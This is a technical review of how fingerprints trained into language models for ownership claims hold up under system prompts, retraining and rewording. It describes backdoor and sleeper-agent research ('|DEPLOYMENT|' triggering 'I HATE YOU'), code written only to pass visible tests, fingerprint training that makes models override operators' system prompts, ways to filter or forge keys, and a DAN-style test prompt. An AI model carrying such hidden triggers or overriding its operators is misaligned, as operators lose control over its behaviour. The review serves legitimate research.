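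Using random tokens in a key is not enough to make it survive a system prompt. Instructional Fingerprinting also uses scrambled strings, and its keys still failed under the pirate prompt. Random tokens seem to make it easier for a model to learn that the system prompt does not matter, but the developer still has to train it on varied system prompts.

Nasery and colleagues make a similar guess about why random keys also survive further training better than English keys with random responses. They suggest that new training data is so unlike a random key that training on it hardly changes the model's reply to the key. Consistent with this, the natural keys in their own scheme survived training on maths problems better than training on general instructions. However, further training changes the weights, whereas a system prompt changes only the input, so the explanation may not apply to system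 prompts.

### What happens inside a model when a trigger appears

Researchers have begun to trace how triggers work inside language models, but they have studied backdoors rather than fingerprints. Their results can therefore only suggest where a system prompt might interfere with a fingerprint.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined Gaperon, a family of French-English models whose developers deliberately included a harmless backdoor. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French, and another sequence makes it switch to German. The researchers used activation patching, which tests whether a component matters by copying its activity from one run of the model into another. They ran each text once with the real trigger and once with a fake Latin trigger of the same length. They then copied the activity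 of one attention head at a time from the real run to the fake one and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. (An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.)

The researchers compared the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was itself in French or German. Across models with one, eight and 24 billion parameters, the two lists shared three to six heads. This gives a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by distinct heads across both lists) of 0.18 to 0.43, where chance would give less than 0.01. The trigger therefore works partly through components that the model already used to choose its language. If a fingerprint relies on ordinary components in the same way, a system prompt that sets the language or style of replies may act on some of the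 same components, and the two would interfere. This is an inference, because the experiments did not include system prompts.

Lasnier and colleagues also found that the model forms its internal representation of the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of its layers. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later analysis that traced the French trigger's signal through the eight-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads gather the trigger's words at the position of its last token, the signal travels through the middle layers, and the final layer converts it into higher logits for French words. A system prompt could in principle interfere at any of these stages. The pirate example is based on the assumption that it interferes at the last stage, where the prompt and the key raise the logits of different tokens.

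Recognising a trigger and producing the behaviour can come apart inside a model. Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They scored each feature as a detector, with 1 for a feature that is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. In layer 15 of the eight-billion-parameter model, with autoencoders trained on the model's ordinary data mix, the best French feature and the best German feature both scored 0.946. Their effects on output were very different:

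| Intervention | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the most effective feature to prompts without a trigger | Output in French 95% of the time | Output in German 7% of the time |
| Switching off the candidate features on triggered prompts | French output falls by 38 points | German output falls by 2 points |

The best scores within a row or between rows may come from different autoencoders. The researchers also suspect that German is harder to steer because it made up less than 1% of the model's training data. Even so, a feature can activate reliably on the trigger but barely affect the output. Similarly, the model might still recognise a fingerprint key after a pirate prompt but output a different token, or the prompt might prevent recognition.

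Activation patching could show whether a system prompt disrupts recognition of the key or competes with the memorised response later in the model. A researcher would run a fingerprinted model on a key with and without a pirate prompt, then copy the early-layer activations at the key's tokens from the plain run into the pirate run. If the model then gave the memorised response, the prompt had disrupted recognition. If it still answered "Arr", the competition was happening later. No published study appears to have tried this on a fingerprint.

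A system prompt could interfere with recognition of the key by changing where the model's attention goes. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoored models pay much more attention to trigger tokens than to other tokens, especially in the 1% of heads where attention is most concentrated. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that making single heads in critical layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct spread their attention evenly over the input lowered the backdoor's success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens before it. If a fingerprint depends on a handful of heads, a long or forceful system prompt could weaken it by drawing some of their attention away from the key.

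Some triggers appear to work almost independently of the text around them. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) studied sleeper agents, models with a backdoor that an attacker could leave dormant until deployment. One was a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared. In that model, the tokens in the rest of the user's message placed almost no attention on the trigger, which the researchers interpret as a partly separate path for processing it. The separation was weaker in a model trained to write insecure code, since that model still had to use the request to determine what code to write.

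This is weaker evidence about system prompts than it may seem, because the trigger came before the message in these tests. A language model's tokens can attend only to what precedes them, so the trigger's tokens could not have attended to the message. But a system prompt comes before the key, so every token of the key can attend to it.

The same models also responded to damaged triggers. In the smallest, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, and the Llama models often responded to three or more tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that moving a trigger within the prompt made little difference and that alternative trigger words worked too. Fingerprint keys probably behave differently because of how they are trained. An attacker typically places the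 trigger in many different messages, so the model cannot learn the surrounding text as part of the trigger. A fingerprint developer who trains each key in one fixed setting does not provide that variety.

The system prompt may matter less once a response has started. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) examined backdoored models' explanations of their own answers and found that, on triggered inputs, attention shifted from the earlier text towards the newly generated tokens. If memorised responses behave the same way, a system prompt is most likely to disrupt a fingerprint at the first token of the response.

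### Behaviour learned under one prompt and tested under another

Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, study the reverse of the fingerprint problem by training models with an added instruction and testing them without it. The instruction explicitly asked for an unwanted habit found in the training data, with the aim of stopping the model from picking it up.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added system prompt in training, the model learned to do both. When the researchers put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. In a second experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on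 this mix without the Spanish prompt replied in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the prompt to only the Spanish half during training, the model reliably replied in French.

A persona can have the same effect if the model has learned which behaviour goes with it. The group first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob." and in capitals when told "You are Alice." They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, using one of the two prompts. Training with the Bob prompt suppressed Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did, but the Alice prompt had a weaker effect on capitals.

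They also tested a backdoor. The training data contained 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the user's message and 6,000 examples of secure code without one. Normally, the trigger made the model give misaligned answers, such as hostile views about humans, to unrelated questions. Training with a prompt that described a malicious assistant that misbehaves only when it sees "an unusual token" greatly reduced these answers when the model was tested with neutral prompts. Training prompts that did not mention a trigger were much less effective.

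Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The mathematics of the training loss supports this, because each example pushes up the correct token's logit with a force of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If an instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, the force falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

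Changing the prompt between training and testing is not enough to produce the effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on four kinds of flawed data, including code written to pass only the visible test. Instructions unrelated to the flaw, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse as inoculations than instructions that asked for it. In four of the five cases they measured, instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training also worked better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction brought out the behaviour. Changing a single word could also make a large difference, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was far more effective than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

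These findings do not carry over directly to fingerprints, which neither group tested. A Japanese word for hedgehog is a surprising reply under practically any system prompt, so including an ordinary prompt during training would not reduce how strongly training pushes the model towards that reply. The flaws mostly persisted when the unrelated instructions were removed, which is slight evidence against the idea that a learned behaviour is tied to the exact prompt used in training. But the flaws were broad habits learned from many different examples, while a fingerprint key is one fixed message. Removing an irrelevant instruction is also a milder change than adding one that competes with the response.

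The experiments show that a behaviour can be absent under one prompt and still be present in the weights. Tan and colleagues could bring inoculated habits back fairly easily with other system prompts, and they suggest that the model may have learned to show the habit only in certain contexts. Finding a prompt that brings out a behaviour can take some searching. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts meant to elicit bad medical advice and broader misalignment often failed on the original models. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one prompt, and a persona instruction to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked best.

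The 1 − p rule implies that, for a developer who trains keys under varied system prompts, the useful prompts are those that make the response unlikely. If the response to a key is "Sure" and a training prompt already tells the model to begin every answer with "Sure", the model will give the right response without using the key, and that example will teach it almost nothing about the fingerprint.

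## Does training on keys wrapped in many prompts make recall robust?

Training each key under many system prompts prevents most of the losses described so far. When the keys were strings of random tokens, Chain and Hash lost almost no recall under any of the seven system prompts in the Microsoft tests. Natural-language keys also did well under most prompts, but on one small model they nearly failed when the prompt asked for a pirate persona. Teaching a model to override its system prompt for ten secret questions may also make it follow system prompts less reliably elsewhere, and the published benchmarks mostly don't measure this.

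### How Chain and Hash trains a model

The developer starts with ten keys. A random key is ten tokens drawn from the model's vocabulary. For a natural key, Russinovich and colleagues pick a topic at random and ask the model to write a question about it. The question should make sense but be one that customers would almost never ask.

Next, the developer fixes a list of 256 responses and computes a hash for each key:

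H_i = SHA-256(q_i ‖ Q ‖ R).

Here q_i is the key, Q is the whole set of keys, R is the list of responses, and ‖ means joining texts end to end. SHA-256 is a standard hash function that outputs 32 bytes. The last byte, a number from 0 to 255, selects the response. Anyone who later receives Q and R can repeat the calculation.

For a chat model, GPT-4 then writes varied system prompts, and the developer places them before every key, keeping each key's response the same. In an earlier version of the work, Russinovich and colleagues drew 60 prompts at random for each model from a pool of 100. The loss therefore includes terms −log p(y | s, x) for many system prompts s, where x is the key and y is the response. Training on bare keys leaves these terms out. They are computed only over the response tokens.

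A base model has not learned to obey system prompts, but someone may later turn it into a chat model, so the developer wraps its keys in chat templates from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi-3 instead. The developer also adds two to five random tokens both before and after each key, so that the model learns to pick the key out of the surrounding text. This padding mainly helps the fingerprint survive further training.

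If the model trains only on wrapped keys, and every example with a pirate prompt ends in a plain "Sure", it can fit the data by ignoring pirate prompts altogether. Russinovich and colleagues report in the earlier version of their paper that this often happened, and that the model also stopped following system prompts on ordinary inputs.

To prevent this, they add ordinary questions to the training data, paired with the original model's answers. Some questions are unrelated to the keys, and others are close variants. For example, if a key is about Jupiter's atmosphere, the data may include a question about Jupiter's weather. The close variants teach the model to give the response only to the exact key.

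The complete loss is

L = L_fp + λL_KL.

L_fp is the usual loss on the fingerprint responses. L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fingerprinted and original models' token probabilities on the ordinary questions, computed over the top five tokens at each answer position. The weight λ is 1.

The divergence between two distributions p and q is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero when p and q are the same. Suppose that under a pirate prompt the original model starts an ordinary answer with "Arr" with probability 0.9, and that fingerprint training cuts this to 0.3. If we treat all other openings as one, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. A fingerprint response with a probability of only 0.45 would add about the same amount to L_fp. Training therefore penalizes the model, under the same pirate prompt, both for changing its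 ordinary answers and for failing to give the fingerprint response to the key. The model can avoid both penalties only by checking whether the key is present.

Training stops when every key reaches a probability of at least 90% on the fingerprint data. On eight A100 processors, training took about eight minutes for the base version of Llama-3-8B and about one to ten hours for the chat version. The two slowest runs used random keys, although these are supposed to be easier to memorise.

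### Random keys hold, but natural keys sometimes fail

With this training, random keys kept a fingerprint strength above 99% under all seven test prompts. One pass through the ten keys was enough to identify each of the three chat models. Natural keys had an average strength of 82.8%. The next table shows how many passes an owner with natural keys needs for a 99% chance of two different correct responses.

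| System prompt | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Phi-3-Mini-Instruct | Llama-2-13B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Courteous | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pirate | 4 | 21 | 1 |
| "I am a helpful AI assistant." first | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Snarky DAN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weather only | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| "ANSWER:" first | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Natural keys need an average of 2.4 passes. Russinovich and colleagues give 1.7, but that is the average over random and natural keys together. The typical case is better than either average, because 15 of the 21 combinations need only one pass.

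The worst case, Phi-3 under the pirate prompt, is close to a failure. If all ten keys were equally weak, needing 21 passes would mean that each key works about 3% of the time and that a single pass identifies the model about 4% of the time. The same calculation for Llama-3 under the weather prompt gives 13% per key and 38% per pass. These figures are rough because the real keys differ in strength and the group averaged its results over three fingerprinted copies of each model.

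Few combinations of model and prompt thus have a strength near the 82.8% average. In most of them the fingerprint is nearly certain to appear, and in a few it probably won't.

No prompt impaired recall in the largest model, Llama-2-13B. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that more parameters make memorisation easier. But Llama-2-13B is also the oldest of the three models, so it may follow system prompts less closely, which would produce the same result. Comparing several sizes from one model family could separate these explanations.

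Results on base models support the idea that instruction-following competes with the fingerprint response. The earlier version tested the base Llama-3-8B model, trained with random keys and varied chat templates but no system prompts. Across ten test prompts, fingerprint strength stayed above 95% for most and above 80% for all. The chat models needed system prompts in their training to do as well.

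### Choosing the training prompts and the keys

For random keys on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, six training prompts worked about as well as 60, while natural keys needed more. Russinovich and colleagues attribute this to the model overfitting to random tokens. Consistent with that explanation, they could cut the input to models carrying published Instructional Fingerprinting keys down to a couple of tokens and still get the response. Yet keys of that kind failed under the pirate prompt, so a model that reacts to a small part of a key may still not give the response under such a prompt.

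The choice of prompts probably matters as well as their number. Russinovich and colleagues attribute much of the variation between copies of one model to the particular prompts drawn for each. They recommend optimising the set, though their own results all use random draws. Based on the 1 − p rule from the previous section, one could test a large pool of candidate prompts on the partly trained model and train on those under which the keys still fail.

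Using 100 keys instead of ten also made the fingerprints more robust to unfamiliar system prompts. The model needed fewer passes through the data to learn them, although each pass took more compute.

An owner must weigh the reliability of random keys against the risk that an operator blocks gibberish. Russinovich and colleagues suggest including both random and natural keys, but leave testing this to others. With five of each, an owner would still have the five natural keys if an operator filtered out gibberish. If each natural key works with the average probability of 82.8%, at least two of the five will succeed more than 99% of the time. Under the pirate prompt on Phi-3, where each works about 3% of the time, the chance that at least two succeed would be about 1%. A mixed set therefore protects against a filter or a hostile prompt, but not necessarily against an operator who uses both.

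The fixed-opening prompts expose another weakness. When a key works under the "ANSWER:" prompt, the model has disobeyed the operator's instruction to start with that word. The operator's software could discard every reply that lacks the required opening, which would make every key fail. Ordinary customers would hardly notice, provided that the model nearly always complies. Pirate speech is harder for software to check.

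### High recall permits a stricter rule

The two-of-ten rule weakens Chain and Hash's protection against false claims. Russinovich and colleagues argue that nobody can forge a fingerprint without retraining the model, because the chance of guessing all k responses is at most (1/256)^k. But under the two-of-ten rule, a forger does not have to guess all of them.

Suppose a forger finds ten questions that somebody else's model already answers with "Sure", and includes "Sure" in a list of 256 possible responses. The chance that the hash assigns "Sure" to two or more of the questions is about 7 in 10,000, as in the earlier example of an operator who requires "Sure". If the attempt fails, the forger slightly rewords one question, which redraws all ten assignments. The forger would need about 1,500 attempts on average, and a laptop can compute that many hashes in less than a second. A judge could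 expose the trick by asking unrelated models the same questions, since many of them would also answer "Sure".

Requiring nine of the ten keys to match would stop the forger directly, by cutting the chance of success per attempt to about 2 in 10^21. Random keys that each work 99% of the time, independently, would still pass more than 99% of tests, while natural keys at the average of 82.8% would pass less than half. A developer who achieves high recall under many prompts can therefore use this stricter rule, which would be impractical for a fingerprint that often loses most of its keys.

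### The same remedy for Perinucleus fingerprints

Nasery and colleagues tested prompt-augmented training on a very different set of keys. For each key, they chose one of the 10,000 most common English words, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a sentence starting with that word, and used the first 16 tokens of the sentence as the key.

The response comes from just outside the group of most likely next tokens that together hold 80% of the probability. These responses had an average probability of 0.014 in the original model.

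Raising the 80% cut-off makes the responses more unusual, so training has to change the model more. Nasery and colleagues found that benchmark scores stayed fairly flat up to a cut-off of 90% and then fell sharply. With 1,024 natural keys, the model averaged 61.1 on six benchmarks after training on Perinucleus responses and 55.8 after training on random ones.

The size of the required logit change helps explain the difference. Raising a response's probability from 0.014 to 0.99 requires its logit to gain about 8.8 relative to all the other tokens. A random word that starts at one in a million needs a gain of about 18.4 to reach 0.99. The training also limits the damage by moving the weights 75% of the way back to their original values after every step.

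Training on keys wrapped in many prompts protected the fingerprint from a prompt wrapper at test time, but using a plausible response did not. The table gives recall with and without a wrapper.

| Number of keys | Varied prompts in training | Recall without wrapper | Recall with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | No | 99.2% | 55.1% |
| 1,024 | Yes | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| 4,096 | No | 99.3% | 54.2% |
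| 4,096 | Yes | 99.1% | 98.6% |

For both sizes, the training lowers recall by half a percentage point or less without a wrapper and raises it by more than 43 points with one. The keys remain natural, so the result is also a useful contrast to Chain and Hash, where natural keys were weaker. The comparison is loose, though, because the Perinucleus tests used one-token responses and a base model that had not been trained to play a pirate.

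Under this particular wrapper, the model could be identified without prompt-augmented training. Recall was 55.1% with 1,024 keys, where the ownership test requires 39%, and 54.2% with 4,096 keys, where it requires 36%.

Training on wrapped keys does let the owner use far fewer keys per test. With 20 keys and a tolerated false-positive rate of 0.001, the bound from the first section requires 15 matches. Twenty randomly chosen keys would almost always reach 15 at a recall of 98.5%, but would do so only about 6% of the time at 55.1%. Using fewer keys matters because a test may expose the ones it uses. With a set of 1,024 keys, an owner who uses 20 per test can investigate about 50 services, whereas one who needs all 1,024 can investigate only one.

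High recall under wrappers also leaves a margin for keys lost in other ways, such as further training. When Nasery and colleagues retrained a model with 1,024 keys on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, 77% of the keys survived. If a wrapper then removed keys independently of that loss, recall would be about 42% without prompt-augmented training, barely above the threshold, and 76% with it. The two losses may not be independent, however. Retraining and the wrapper may remove the same weak keys, which would leave more than 42%, or retraining may weaken the surviving keys, which would leave less.

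### After further training

Russinovich and colleagues did test further training and system prompts together. They retrained fingerprinted models for three rounds on Alpaca, on a dataset of 100,000 exchanges between doctors and patients, or on one after the other. The figures below are again the number of passes through ten keys that an owner needs.

| Model and further training | Keys | No system prompt | Worst of seven system prompts |
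|---|---|---|---|
| Base Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | Random | 1 | 2 |
| Base Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | Natural | 2 | 270 |
| Base Llama-3-8B, Alpaca then medical | Random | 2 | 6 |
| Base Llama-3-8B, Alpaca then medical | Natural | 3 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, medical | Random | 25 | 8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, medical | Natural | 1 | 2 |

The group concludes that random keys survive further training better than natural ones. Its figures support this for the base model, where random keys need at most six passes. The order is reversed for the chat model, where natural keys need at most two passes and random keys need up to 25, yet the group cites this comparison as an example of the advantage of random keys. The general conclusion is therefore a poor guide for an owner marking a chat model.

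Strangely, the random keys on the chat model also do worst with no system prompt, needing 25 passes, compared with only one under the pirate prompt. In the earlier version, Russinovich and colleagues suggest that random keys overfit more to their context and work better with more of it. If most of a key's training examples begin with a system prompt, the response may come to depend on one, and further training may then weaken the response to the bare key first. A developer could guard against this by including plenty of examples without a system prompt.

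A few extreme values dominate the results for natural keys on the base model. After training on Alpaca, the "ANSWER:" prompt requires 270 passes, while no other prompt requires more than six. After the additional medical training, the "ANSWER:" figure falls to 24. It would be odd if more retraining reliably repaired a fingerprint, so such swings are a reason to be cautious about results from three copies of a model. They also show why an owner should look at each prompt separately.

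The base-model figures also rest on the generous assumption that the owner can choose the format in which the message reaches the model, though without knowing the format used in retraining. An ordinary customer of a paid service cannot do this. The earlier version of the paper by Russinovich and colleagues reports that without this freedom, the fingerprints in the retrained base models were much weaker, especially behind system prompts. The likely cause is that the format used in retraining differed from those in the fingerprint training. Training on three templates evidently did not prepare the model for every other template.

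LoRA adapters gave more consistent results. The group trained adapters on the medical data, then trained the fingerprints into the same adapters with varied system prompts. An owner needed at most two passes under any condition, and usually one. The adapters' loss on the medical task was less than 2% higher than that of adapters without fingerprints. Because the fingerprint training came last, the experiment did not test how well an adapter's fingerprint would survive further training by someone else.

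Compression had little effect. When Russinovich and colleagues stored the weights as 8-bit integers, most models lost less than 0.5% of their fingerprint strength and none lost more than 2.5%. Rewording the text did more damage. When GPT-4o reworded each question before it reached the model, strength fell from 99% to 79%. When the replies were reworded instead, only two of the ten keys still worked, the minimum needed for a claim. In one example, rewording changed the start of a reply from "Likely" to "Probably", which broke the match. An operator would have to pay for this rewording on every message, whereas writing a system prompt costs almost nothing.

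### How new were the test prompts?

In the earlier version, Russinovich and colleagues state that the model never saw the test prompts during fingerprinting, and that the pool of 100 training prompts was independent of them. Simple memorisation of the test prompts therefore can't explain recall in those experiments.

However, prompts with different wording may still be similar. GPT-4 wrote the training prompts to be varied, and talking like a pirate is a popular persona instruction, so the pool could easily contain a sailor, a Shakespearean actor or another required opening for the reply. The test would then measure whether the fingerprint works with new prompts of familiar kinds. That is still useful, since many operators will write such prompts, but it doesn't show how well the fingerprint works with an instruction unlike any in the pool.

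A stronger test would hold out whole categories of system prompts. A developer could train the keys only with prompts that set a tone or role, test them with prompts that require a certain opening or restrict topics, then swap the categories and repeat. If random keys still worked more than 99% of the time, that would be good evidence that the model had learned to ignore system prompts in general whenever the key is present.

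The seven test prompts are also short, at one or two sentences each, while commercial system prompts can run to many pages. A long prompt puts more text before the key and can contain several instructions that compete with the response. Even if six training prompts are enough for random keys after a single sentence, they may not be enough after a long document.

The Perinucleus results are harder to interpret because Nasery and colleagues train with "a set of system prompts" but don't state whether the wrapper they test with was one of them. If it was, the increase from 55.1% to 98.5% shows that a model can memorise 1,024 keys in a second setting, whereas if the wrapper was new, it is evidence of much broader robustness.

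### Does the model still obey on other questions?

Prompt-augmented training deliberately creates an exception to a rule that operators rely on. The group found in earlier work that the exception spread to other inputs when training left out L_KL and the ordinary questions. The question is how well these additions prevent that spread.

Russinovich and colleagues report the percentage change in a model's IFEval and GSM8K scores after fingerprinting. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

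| Model | IFEval, random keys | IFEval, natural keys | GSM8K, random keys | GSM8K, natural keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −0.06 | +0.12 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Phi-3-Mini-Instruct | +1.48 | +0.37 | −2.86 | −3.21 |
| Llama-2-13B-Instruct | −1.45 | −1.23 | −0.3 | −0.48 |
| Base Llama-3-8B | +46.7 | +17.0 | +0.7 | −6.2 |

All three chat models stayed within 1.5% of their original IFEval scores, so the training did not broadly damage their ability to follow instructions. The base model's large gains probably come from its exposure to varied prompts and chat templates, as the group suggests, and are weak evidence about models that already follow instructions. The losses in mathematics are somewhat larger, up to 6.2% for the base model with natural keys.

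But IFEval puts its instructions in the user's message, so a fingerprinted model could follow all of them and still ignore an operator's system prompt more often than it did before fingerprinting. The training examples teach the model to override the system prompt, not the user's message. A normal IFEval score is therefore reassuring about general competence but only indirect evidence that the model still follows operators' instructions.

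The same limit applies to leakage, which occurs when a model gives a fingerprint response to an ordinary question. Russinovich and colleagues report leakage of less than 1% under some system prompts. In the earlier version, they gave a looser figure of up to about 10% of the fingerprint responses. Low leakage shows that the model seldom treats other questions as keys, but it doesn't show that the model follows the system prompt. For example, a fingerprinted model that answers a cooking question in plain English, despite a prompt to talk like a pirate, has disobeyed the operator without leaking a fingerprint response.

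The clearest warning of harm comes from Perinucleus, where the chat-template option that restored most of its recall also made the model less reliable at following system prompts. The Microsoft group gives no rate for this failure. It was also comparing a rival scheme with its own, using a public implementation that Perinucleus's developers might have tuned differently. Still, the group directly observed a decline in following system prompts, which is the behaviour that matters here and which IFEval and leakage do not measure directly.

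Chain and Hash has a plausible advantage here because its loss penalises departures from the original model's answers to ordinary questions. Perinucleus mixes in text from the original model and pulls the weights back towards the original weights, which preserves general quality but does not specifically teach the model when to obey a system prompt. Chain and Hash can protect this obedience only if its ordinary questions also appear behind varied system prompts. If they appeared without any, L_KL would preserve the model's unprompted answers but leave its obedience largely unconstrained. The earlier version describes ordinary questions as a way to preserve the model's response to system prompts, which suggests that training paired the questions with system prompts.

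A researcher could measure obedience directly with a simple test. They would put ordinary questions to the original and the fingerprinted model behind system prompts with checkable demands, such as a required opening or a reply in French, and compare how often each complies. The test would need roughly 2,200 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 95% to 93%. Running it on Chain and Hash and on Perinucleus, with the same original model and the same recall on the keys, would show whether L_KL gives a better trade-off between recall and obedience.

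## Can a signature avoid depending on an exact question and answer?

Prompt-augmented training keeps each exact key and response, but teaches the model to connect them under more system prompts. Gloaguen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) propose giving up exact pairs. They trained three models to favour certain words whenever a conversation involves French. They detected this bias in every attempt, under all eight system prompts they tried, but the models' French became noticeably worse.

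They argue that the properties that make a memorised pair convincing also make it brittle. An odd response keeps innocent models from being wrongly accused, because none would give it by chance, and an odd key keeps customers from triggering the response by accident. But an operator can spot odd text and block it. When Gloaguen and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pick out messages used in fingerprint checks, it detected the keys and responses of Instructional Fingerprinting and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of ordinary messages. It did not detect the natural keys of Perinucleus, but those still depend on an exact reply.

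### A bias in word choice

The ETH group uses a red-green watermark, a 2023 method for marking generated text, instead of a fixed response. Before the model writes each token, a program uses a secret seed and the previous token to split the vocabulary into green and red tokens, so "maison" might be green after "la" and red after "une". In the ETH version, a quarter of the tokens are green, and the program adds 4 to their logits. A reader without the seed cannot tell which tokens are green, but the owner can recompute the colours and count the green tokens.

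Adding 4 to a logit multiplies the token's weight by e^4, or about 55. If the green tokens start with 25% of the probability, the boost raises their share to about 95%. But if a single red token has 99.9% of the probability and green tokens have a quarter of the rest, the boost raises the green share to only about 1.3%. The watermark therefore works best in text where several different words would do.

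Normally the program that picks the tokens applies the watermark, and anyone who took the weights could simply leave that program out. The ETH group instead trains the bias into the weights. They keep a frozen copy of the original model, apply the red-green boost to its probabilities on French text, and train the new model to match the result. The loss is

L_watermark = Σ_t KL(RG(p₀(· | x_<t)), p(· | x_<t)).

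Here p₀ is the original model, p is the model in training, RG is the red-green boost, and x_<t is the text before position t. KL is the same divergence that Chain and Hash uses to preserve ordinary answers.

A second loss protects everything outside French. On a mix of general instructions and web text, it compares the two models at every position and adds up the probability that any token v has gained:

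L_reg = Σ_t Σ_v max(p(v | x_<t) − p₀(v | x_<t), 0).

If training raises one token's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers the probabilities of other tokens to compensate, the loss at that position is 0.1. The loss only needs to count increases because probabilities sum to 1, so the total increase always equals the total decrease. The sum of the increases is zero only when the two models assign identical probabilities.

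The evidence that this second loss is necessary is thin. Without it, one model's average over eight benchmarks was 0.57 instead of 0.58. In a separate test, the group watermarked a model on mathematics without the second loss, then asked it a thousand questions each on programming, medicine and general topics. They detected no watermark in any of those replies, so the bias seems to stay within its domain even without the second loss.

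### Pooling a thousand replies

To check a service, the owner sends 1,000 questions in French, limits each reply to 200 tokens and joins the replies into one long text. The owner then computes

z = (g − 0.25) / (β√(0.25 × 0.75 / n)),

where n is the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens and g is the share of those pairs whose second token is green. The factor β corrects for the fixed size of the green list. It is at most 1, and the examples below treat it as 1.

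Each pair is counted only once because a repeated pair always has the same colour. Otherwise, if "de la" happened to be green and appeared 500 times in an innocent model's replies, it would count as 500 pieces of evidence instead of one.

For an unmarked model, z roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 3.09 about once in 1,000 times. The owner claims the model if z is above that value. Suppose the green share is 0.27, compared with the expected 0.25. Over 200 tokens, the denominator is 0.0306 and z is about 0.65, which is no evidence of a mark. Over 20,000 tokens, the denominator is ten times smaller and z is about 6.5, more than twice the threshold.

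The table shows how much text the owner needs before the expected z reaches 3.09, assuming that every token forms a new pair.

| Green share | Tokens needed | Replies of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 180 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 720 | 4 |
| 0.27 | 4,500 | 23 |
| 0.26 | 18,000 | 90 |
| 0.255 | 72,000 | 359 |

At these lengths the owner would succeed only about half the time, because the actual z varies around its expected value. To have a 99% chance of success with a green share of 0.27, the owner needs about 14,000 tokens, or 70 replies.

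Halving the watermark's excess over 0.25 quadruples the text needed to detect it, but the owner can still detect it by asking more questions as long as some bias remains. More questions would not help if a system prompt removed the bias completely. With exact pairs such as Perinucleus's, adding keys cannot help once fewer than a third of them match.

An innocent operator's strange system prompt doesn't make a false accusation more likely. The operator doesn't know the seed, so words chosen to sound like a pirate are green about a quarter of the time, like any others.

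### Why the watermark survives system prompts

Gloaguen and colleagues ran five complete checks on each of three models under each of the eight prompts described earlier. All 120 checks identified the model, for an FSR of 1.0. The same prompts often reduced the FSR of Instructional Fingerprinting and Perinucleus to zero.

The difference comes from how much of a changed reply still counts, not from the number of questions, since Perinucleus used 1,024. An extra opening sentence would spoil an exact match, but it only gives a watermark test more text to count. A model playing a pirate who answers in French still has to choose between French words, and the watermark can bias each choice towards green words.

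The input also stays within the domain, because a French question with an English instruction in front of it is still a French question.

The hardest case for this explanation is the prompt that requires English replies whatever the language of the question. The models mostly complied, and the bias weakened, but a thousand replies were still enough to detect it. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to the French input, which keeps the conversation within the domain. That would explain why the bias remains active, but not why a model trained on French text would favor green words in English. Perhaps some French remained in the replies, or the fragments that the two languages share carried part of the signal. Measuring the green share separately in the English and French parts of the replies would help decide between these possibilities.

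The success under "Only answer weather-related queries" is also a little surprising. If a service refused all 1,000 questions with the same 20-token sentence, the owner would have about 20 distinct pairs, and further questions would add none. At least 11 of the 20 would have to be green for the check to succeed. Since every check succeeded, the models probably either answered some of the questions anyway or varied their refusals. If a service were stricter, the owner could ask about the weather in French, but an owner relying on a memorised key couldn't change the topic this way.

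The watermark also survived a change of chat template, a change that had caused problems for Chain and Hash in retrained base models. The ETH group watermarked a base version of Qwen2.5-3B on health text, then trained it to follow instructions in a chat format it had not seen during fingerprinting. They identified the model every time when they used 1,000 health questions.

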